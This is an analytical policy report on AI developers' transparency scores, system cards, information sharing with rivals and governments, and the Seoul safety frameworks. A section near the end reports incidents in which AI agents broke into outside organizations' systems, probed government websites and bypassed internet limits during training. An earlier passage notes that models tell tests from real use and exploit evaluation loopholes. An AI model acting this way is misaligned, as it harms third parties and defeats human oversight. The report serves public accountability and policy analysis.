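The table compares the three editions.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
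| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Source of information | Public material gathered by the researchers | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies; material gathered by the researchers for six |

The 2025 average is 40.69, which some accounts report as 40 and others as 41. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition, the third, as current.

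The 21-point rise in 2024 clearly came from a change in how the researchers collected information. For the first edition, they searched for public information themselves and let companies dispute the scores. For the second, they asked each company to submit a report for them to publish, and the companies used those reports to disclose information they had never made public. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, and every company returning from the 2023 edition did so on at least one. For three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information earned about half of their points.

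This is better evidence of additional effort than anything available for the White House promise, because the researchers know what was public before they asked and what the companies added when they answered. Some additions took little effort, such as a statement that a company had used no human labor to create its training data. Others were more substantial, including the first figures some companies gave for the computing power behind their flagship models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made their White House promises when the first edition appeared. Those promises had not covered most of the missing information, and each company disclosed some of it only after receiving a specific request tied to a public score.

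### Why the average fell in 2025

The indicators changed between the two editions, so the drop from 58 to 40 does not measure how much less companies disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team revised the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and making several existing indicators stricter. Earlier editions, for example, had two indicators for whether a developer defined and described its model's capabilities. The 2025 edition replaced them with one for whether the developer disclosed which specific capabilities it worked to improve in the later stages of training. A company could therefore publish the same kind of document in both years and lose points.

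Four companies also entered the index for the first time: Alibaba (which scored 26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall in the average, before adjusting for the harder indicators.

Participation also fell. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 30%, or seven of 23, in 2025. These figures also cover different pools of companies, since the researchers contacted more in 2025, including Chinese ones. But the number of reports companies submitted halved, from fourteen to seven, and all seven came from companies that had taken part before. Anthropic and Mistral, which had prepared reports in 2024, left the researchers to compile the first drafts in 2025.

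Writing a report takes staff time, but Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the project scored considerably higher. Lower participation may therefore explain part of Mistral's fall from 55 to 18. It can't fully explain lower scores, because Anthropic also stopped preparing its own report and lost only five points.

Meta is the strongest case for a real decline. Its score fell from 60 to 31, although it did submit a report. Amazon lost only two points under the same new indicators and Google lost six, so stricter indicators are unlikely to explain Meta's loss of 29. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second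 to fifth. Rankings are more reliable than averages when the indicators change, because every company in a given year is scored on the same ones, though a new set can still suit some companies more than others.

Companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. It still finished third, with 66 points, so a high total score can hide reduced disclosure in some areas.

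### The middle of the table

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. It disclosed six things that no other company did, and it was the only one to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. IBM also let outside parties, such as auditors, see that data.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. A score of 14 brings bad press, but moving from 40 to 80 would mean telling rivals about training methods and computing power, and few people choose a chatbot for its developer's transparency score.

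The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Meta, at 31, scored one point below DeepSeek and only five above Alibaba. Neither Chinese company submitted a report or otherwise seems to have tried for a respectable score, so a company can score in the middle without aiming to. The same researchers also conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and that industry-wide pressures matter less. Both claims can be true if the pressure falls only on the most prominent American companies, but the index scores can't show whether those companies share a fear of embarrassment or just a way of doing business.

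A company's business model seems to affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, finished in the middle group. On average, these four earned about five times as many points as the other nine for information about data, computing and other inputs. A bank that builds a product on another company's model has lawyers who will ask where the training data came from. Ordinary ChatGPT users rarely ask, and a company that discloses this anyway may be helping people who want to sue it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which gives every developer a reason to be careful about what it says about its data.

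Whether a company signed the White House commitments is a much weaker predictor of its openness. AI21 Labs and Writer never signed, yet both scored higher in the 2025 edition of the index than every signatory except IBM. Among the low scorers, xAI and Midjourney also never signed, and they published nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Most of the index covers information that signatories never promised to publish, so the scores don't show whether they kept their commitments. The scores do suggest that a company's openness depends more on who its customers are than on whether it signed.

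### Late and missing reports

Three releases in the spring of 2025 show how a signatory could fall short of public expectations without clearly breaking its commitments. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the gap by saying the release was experimental. Stanford HAI calls the model card and the technical report "significantly delayed" and notes that British lawmakers scrutinized Google over its public commitments to release such documents.

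Meta released Llama 4 in early April with a model card but without the technical report researchers had hoped for. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one.

The 2023 promise gives critics little basis for faulting any of the three. It sets no deadline, so a late report still counts. It also doesn't require a separate technical report if the model card covers the listed topics. Whether OpenAI had to publish a report for GPT-4.1 depends on the unresolved meaning of "current industry frontier". It did if the phrase refers to the frontier in July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, but not if it refers to the frontier at the time of each release. OpenAI did publish benchmark results for GPT-4.1 on coding and following instructions. Disclosures of this kind help sell a model, and they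 were the ones all sixteen signatories had made by the end of 2024.

A three-week delay matters because people use a new model most eagerly in its first days, and a report that arrives later can't inform their decision to rely on it. Outside researchers also lose the chance to challenge a weak safety argument before the model is in wide use. A company that knows it can publish later has less reason to finish its tests before launch.

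### Longer system cards

Despite these lapses, the leading developers' best system cards have become far more informative. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, includes an account of METR's test that METR drafted itself. Some disclosures are uncomfortable for the company, which suggests the reports are not only advertising. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

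Longer reports don't necessarily let readers check more. Wan and colleagues found that companies test their flagship models extensively but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders evaluate a model before release. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a test worthless, because a model that saw the answers during training may score well from memory.

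Even accurately reported test results can make a model look safer than it is. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could behave better under test than it would with customers. To judge that risk, readers need to know how the developer checked for it, but companies tend to leave out such details about their methods.

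Some of the most basic facts about models are missing too. In the 2025 index, Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned no points for model information, a group of four indicators covering details such as a model's size and architecture. The companies have commercial reasons to keep these details secret, and the White House promise didn't require them to publish them. But a long system card can make it seem that a company has disclosed everything important, even though the company chose the topics.

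### When the law requires a report

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (*Silent Revision*, 2026), made part of the sixth promise compulsory. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release such a model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

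The deadline is the biggest improvement on the White House text. A developer covered by the law can no longer release a model and publish the required report three weeks later. It might still argue that an "experimental" version doesn't count as a release, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can use.

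In other ways the law is narrower than the promise. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition excludes bias and discrimination, so publishing a discussion of societal risks, which only seven signatories had done adequately, remains voluntary. Large developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

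The duty to publish risk results also falls mainly on companies that were already doing so. Five of the six Forum members had published safety evaluations by the end of 2024. None of the other ten signatories had received credit for doing so, and many of those train models well below the law's threshold. The law mostly prevents the leading developers from disclosing less than they already do. It could require more of a company like xAI, which is large enough to build frontier models and disclosed very little in 2025.

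New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it can't have influenced what companies have published so far, except perhaps by giving them a reason to prepare.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, which is one of the subjects on which companies are most secretive, according to the transparency index. Most of the technical documentation, however, goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce serious risks. Regulators may therefore receive much information that never appears in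 a system card.

According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the first index for the AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. Its list of questions may therefore have had more effect through legislation than by embarrassing companies.

Evidence that legal duties have changed what companies publish is still weak. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies in 2025, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already fairly open may have been more willing to sign, and scores from a single year can't rule that out.

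*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the AI Act calls for. The average score was 64%. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38 of 42 points. Eight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI shared third place with 31 points each. They included Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, which came out in 2024, before the documentation duties took effect, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which came out days after.

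That comparison shows no sign that the new duties immediately improved documentation, but it covers only a few models, all of which users can download. A developer that releases a model days after a deadline has also had little time to change its habits. Apertus shows that a developer can document a model much more fully when it plans to from the start.

The 2025 transparency index could provide a better test. It came out on December 9, 2025, about three weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it recorded what companies disclosed just before California required anything of them. If the next edition keeps the same indicators, researchers could compare the items the law covers with those it doesn't. A rise in published risk assessments without a similar rise in information about energy use or data workers would suggest that the law was responsible.

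## Sharing information with rivals and governments

Some of what a developer learns about its models is too dangerous to publish. If a system card explained a reliable way around a model's safeguards, criminals could use it, but other developers could also use it to fix the same weakness in their own models. The second promise of July 2023 covers information like this, which a company can share privately.

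The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. They also committed to "establish or join" a forum for developing shared standards and good practice. Such a forum "can" circulate information about new capabilities and threats, but the text doesn't require it. Joining is the only definite duty, so a company that joined a forum and never shared information with it would arguably have kept the promise.

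### Membership and actual sharing

Wang and colleagues split the promise into four indicators. The table shows how many of the sixteen signatories earned the point for each, based on published evidence up to the end of 2024.

| Indicator | Companies | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | 100% | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
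| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Belongs to a forum that circulates information about risks | 7 | 43.8% | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

The companies earned 34 of 64 possible points, or 53%, but 16 of the points they earned were for joining the consortium. On the other three indicators, they earned 18 of 48, or 37.5%.

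The researchers did not count the consortium as a way of sharing non-public information, because they found no evidence that companies told it anything they had not already made public. By the same rule, they gave Adobe no credit for working with other companies on origin labels or for holding an annual event with government, and they did not count selling AI to agencies, testifying to Congress or answering investigators as sharing with government. These exclusions seem right, since an executive's testimony is public and a company under investigation isn't sharing information voluntarily.

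They were more generous about the Frontier Model Forum, giving a company both of the middle points for being a member. But the Forum's members signed their agreement on sharing information in March 2025, three months after the cutoff for evidence. The members may have exchanged information informally before that, but membership at the end of 2024 was weak evidence that they had.

Outside the Forum, only IBM, Salesforce and Scale AI got the point for sharing with other companies. The written explanation of Scale AI's scores doesn't support giving it that point, so the 56.3% should arguably be 50%. Stability AI was the only non-member credited with belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks.

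The scores could also be too low, because a confidential exchange that works as intended leaves little for an outsider to find. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may not have the authority to disclose what it has told a government or another company. Public documents show who joined what but not how much information they shared, so they are a poorer guide to this promise than to most of the others.

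### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's founders tasked it with setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI safety. That closely matches the promise they had just made in July 2023.

It took twenty months to get from that task to a signed agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what members could share. All the members then signed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information:

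- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share what they know about who is behind an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

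The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. If so, they have shared information as promised, not just joined the Forum. But this evidence comes from the Forum itself, which runs the exchange. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

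The companies had their own reasons to share some of this information. A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot may work on another's, so each member gains from a common collection. A company gives away little by contributing, because rivals learn about an attacker's methods and not about how the company builds its models. Telling rivals about a new capability is riskier, because it could show them how far ahead the company is and what is worth copying. One would expect members to share jailbreaks more freely than news of their own models' dangerous abilities. The Forum's examples of what members have shared fit that expectation, though they are only examples.

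The members also appear to have used the Forum to protect their products. A business-advice page called *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which can be a cheap way to copy its abilities. This account is secondhand but plausible, because all three companies lose money when someone copies their models. Distillation is also partly a safety issue, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

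The promise probably helped bring about the Forum's agreement. The Forum calls the agreement the first of its kind, which implies that the members had no comparable arrangement in 2023, and it covers almost exactly the subjects the promise listed. The long delay suggests that the companies did not find it easy to set up. But three of the six were soon using the channel for a commercial problem, and they might have built something similar for that purpose without the promise.

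In June 2026 the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it had six member firms, the same six as two years earlier (Meserole, 2026). The other ten White House signatories are not members, and neither is xAI. The absence of Adobe, one of those signatories, probably matters little for dangerous capabilities. But xAI is a frontier developer, so a warning sent through the Forum would not automatically reach everyone who needs it.

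In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for companies that share information. It suggested that a developer could brief an agency on a new capability or on early red-teaming results. These briefings could be informal and ongoing, with both sides agreeing on what was useful to share. That would suit the companies, because they would keep control over what the government heard. Officials could also get information earlier than they would from a formal report.

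### Testing agreements with the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government through their August 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported.

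On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model could do without them. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems.

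Google and Microsoft would now also get the point under Wang and colleagues' standard, raising the share of signatories that get it from 12.5% to 25%. The announcement did not name Amazon or Meta.

The promise was to share information, which is somewhat different from giving officials access to a model. Access lets officials learn what their own tests reveal. A company that shares information also tells them what it has noticed, such as an odd result in an internal test that CAISI would not have thought to run. The agreements provide for both testing and information-sharing, so both may be happening, but the number of evaluations is evidence only of the testing.

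The 2023 promise can't explain all of this growth, because xAI signed an agreement without having made it, and Google and Microsoft signed theirs almost three years after making it. More recent events fit the timing better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, so they could strengthen their defenses before wider release. Governments and developers both had a new reason to want officials to see models before the public did.

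### The order of June 2026

Four weeks after the new CAISI agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave companies a second way to show their models to the government. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

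Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, which can be much later. The developer and the government then work together to choose the trusted partners.

The order also says officials may share their test results with developers "as appropriate". A separate clearinghouse, which AI companies can join voluntarily, is to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. This comes close to the kind of exchange promised in 2023, although it covers flaws that AI can find in other people's software and not flaws in the AI itself.

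The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license or preclearance, but companies may not feel free to refuse. In late June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to trusted organizations that the government had vetted, and that it was doing so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. She thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

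That last judgment may be too strong, because no law obliges a company to submit its model. But a company that has just seen a competitor's products go offline has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever it promised in 2023, so any sharing that follows is weak evidence of whether voluntary promises work.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent.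 If the framework does restrict sharing abroad, a company could keep its promise to share with the US government but have to break it with other governments.

There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews are mainly valuable for giving the government a head start in cyber offense and defense, which it would want to keep private. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but objects to the lack of public thresholds and deadlines. She points out that export rules have long included public limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Her comparison is persuasive because companies could use a published threshold to know when to submit a model for review, without attackers learning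 how the tests work.

### What happened when agents broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems, so the companies had serious incidents to share. These incidents showed a dangerous capability, one of the subjects covered by the 2023 promise. This capability also seems to fall under the Forum's third category, which includes cyberattacks and autonomy.

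The signatories had promised to work toward sharing information, but they had not agreed to any deadline for reporting such an incident or to warn its victims. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a set period, and from incident response, in which it works with the people affected to contain the damage as it happens.

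The table gives the main dates for four incidents or groups of incidents. The dates for the first come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported on the probing of government websites in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), and the Press Trust of India reported on the last incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

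| Incident | When it happened | When the company recognized it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report followed on August 26 |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems during tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | By September 25 | By September 25, from OpenAI |
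| An OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25, from OpenAI |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI concluded, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A stronger promise to share information would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its agents, but better monitoring of them might have. The technical report came 37 days later, which is not unreasonable for a detailed investigation, though a short warning to other developers could have been sent sooner.

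Anthropic's earliest breach happened at least three months before the company disclosed it, and the dates don't show when Anthropic noticed. If it noticed quickly, it kept a serious matter from the public for months. If it noticed only in July, its models had been inside other organizations' systems without its knowledge. Only the first failure has much to do with sharing information. Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach in early September.

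OpenAI disclosed the September 20 incident within five days, much sooner than it published its technical report on Hugging Face. The company may have learned to speak up earlier, but the later incident was also less serious and easier to explain. OpenAI was also announcing a pause in some of its work at the same time, and would have had to give a reason for it anyway.

These dates also don't show when each company told the affected organizations or the government. For a victim, the date it was told matters most, because it may need to change passwords or check what an agent took. The dates don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic privately warned the other members of the Forum, either. A private warning in July would have been a good use of the 2025 agreement, since other developers were running similar agents.

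Disclosed incidents alone don't reliably show how safe a company is. A developer that doesn't look for escaped agents will have none to report, and one that hides incidents will look safer than one that discloses them. That Google and Meta don't appear in the table is therefore not evidence that their agents stayed within bounds.

### Why a company might keep quiet

Companies have several possible reasons to hold back, and some have better evidence behind them than others.

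Protecting trade secrets is the reason for withholding information that has the most direct evidence. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the pace of its research, Sam McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as a reason. The June order also requires protections for intellectual property when officials receive a model, so the government takes the concern seriously. But the concern mostly applies to information about how a company builds its models. A company can tell a rival that its agents escaped from a test, and roughly what they did, without revealing how it trained them.

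Sharing information also carries legal risk. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and anything a company writes about a breach could help the other side in court. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it mentions AI agents. It is unclear whether this could apply to a developer whose agents broke out during a test, but a careful lawyer would consider it before the company sent anyone a detailed account. The Forum has asked for legal protections, which suggests that its members see a problem, though companies would welcome such protections whether or not they had been withholding information. None of this shows that fear of a lawsuit delayed any particular disclosure.

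Competition law probably mattered more at the start. Rivals who share information in private can attract antitrust scrutiny, a fear Ee and O'Brien mentioned in 2023. The year the Forum spent with its members' lawyers may reflect this fear, although the lawyers may have been just as worried about confidentiality. Since March 2025 the members have had an agreed list of what they may share, and they say they have used it. Competition law is therefore a poor explanation for silence on those subjects now, and it was never much of a reason to keep information from the government.

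Security is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason not to share one with a few trusted recipients, which is the kind of sharing the promise was meant to cover. Limited sharing still carries some risk, since each additional recipient could leak the jailbreak. The order addresses this risk by making access subject to safeguards against insiders.

Embarrassment is the hardest reason to prove, because companies are unlikely to admit it. The comment on the Forum's agreement suggests that a company's legal and communications staff might approve sharing safety research with other developers more readily than publishing it, partly because sharing carries less risk of bad press. That is a guess, but it fits the signatories' public reports, in which they disclosed much more about their models' capabilities than about their failures. Embarrassment doesn't always prevent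 disclosure, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that made them look bad. In the Hugging Face case, though, OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent, because the victim had already gone public and was presumably looking for the culprit.

Legal protections like those the Forum wants would reduce the risk of lawsuits and antitrust trouble, but not the risk of embarrassment. A duty to report incidents would address embarrassment more directly, because a company would lose less by being candid if its rivals had to be candid too. At least one related bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is before Congress. According to De Mooy, it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident.

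## The Seoul promise to stop when risks are too high

None of the eight White House promises barred a company from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The British and South Korean governments tried to address this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to set limits on the risks they would accept and, in the extreme, to stop work on any model they could not keep within those limits.

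The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. They include the seven companies that first signed at the White House, Cohere, IBM and seven newcomers, among them xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Four more (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) joined later. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

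### What the companies agreed to

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text of the commitments, including what a framework should contain. The company should name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It should also describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds.

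The signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that matches the eight White House promises one for one. By May 2024, governments and companies were describing the 2023 promises as existing good practice, and Seoul added the frameworks and the promise to stop.

Under the Seoul promise, each company picks its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Home governments and other "trusted actors" can give input but don't make these decisions. The promise covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it may not apply to a company that falls behind.

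Companies may also change their approach over time if they publish their reasons. It is unclear whether this lets them change only how they keep the promise to stop, or also lets them abandon the promise.

Three of the leading developers were already doing much of this. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment. The other thirteen original signatories had much more to do to meet the commitments.

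### How a threshold is meant to work

Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

Anthropic tests its models for this ability. A model that has it needs stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, checks on users exempt from the filters, and tighter security for the weights. Someone then has to judge the remaining risk. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Under the Seoul promise, a company that could not get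 the risk below its own threshold would have to stop.

Test results may not show clearly whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

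In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This was a fairly easy case, because the company could build the safeguards at a reasonable cost and did not have to stop anything. A threshold puts much more pressure on a company that doesn't yet know how to make its model safe enough.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

In March 2025, weeks after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven of the twenty signatories as having published no framework. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves eleven companies that had published the kind of framework they promised, one of them only in draft.

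Nvidia then published a framework. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks, from 60% of the signatories. The six companies that had published nothing were 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. One of them may have published a framework since, so the total for late 2026 is probably at least twelve.

Even so, the promise seems to have prompted additional effort. Nine companies that apparently had no such framework when the first sixteen signed had one within about a year. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and had published no framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The comparison is rough, since companies willing to write a framework were also more likely to sign. But this promise was much easier to check than most of the White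 House list, because it had a public deadline and called for a document that anyone could look for.

Three of the six companies with no framework are Chinese, and China has developed pledges of its own. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published an example framework that companies can choose to adopt. It includes "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

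### What the frameworks actually commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization that studies AI risk management, scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement about what a company "may" do.

The researchers scored only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices it described elsewhere and lost no points for ignoring its own policy. The table gives each company's overall score and its score for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and the policy on stopping.

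| Company | Overall | Thresholds and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their safety rules, and some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. A more forgiving standard is the best that AI companies have already done. A framework that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. G42's third place needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write its framework.

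Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the abilities that would count as dangerous, and many relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help was meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Most of the companies therefore published frameworks as required, but not ones that could be checked.

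Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest on the policy for stopping, with 50% each, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. A score of 50% seems generous for xAI, which wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

xAI also shows how easily a threshold can disappear. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. The final framework came out in August without them. A company can have good reasons to drop a badly chosen threshold, but dropping one a month after releasing a model that exceeds it calls for an explanation, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear one.

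### How four companies changed their stopping clauses

In the summer of 2026, a Future of Life Institute review panel found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which built the most capable models, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel called this "moving the goalposts".

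| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: no training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | February 2026: promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | The promise to delay depends on its lead or on rivals' safeguards |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development if a model's risk is still "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: will "halt further development" at critical thresholds, but leaders may accept remaining risk | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
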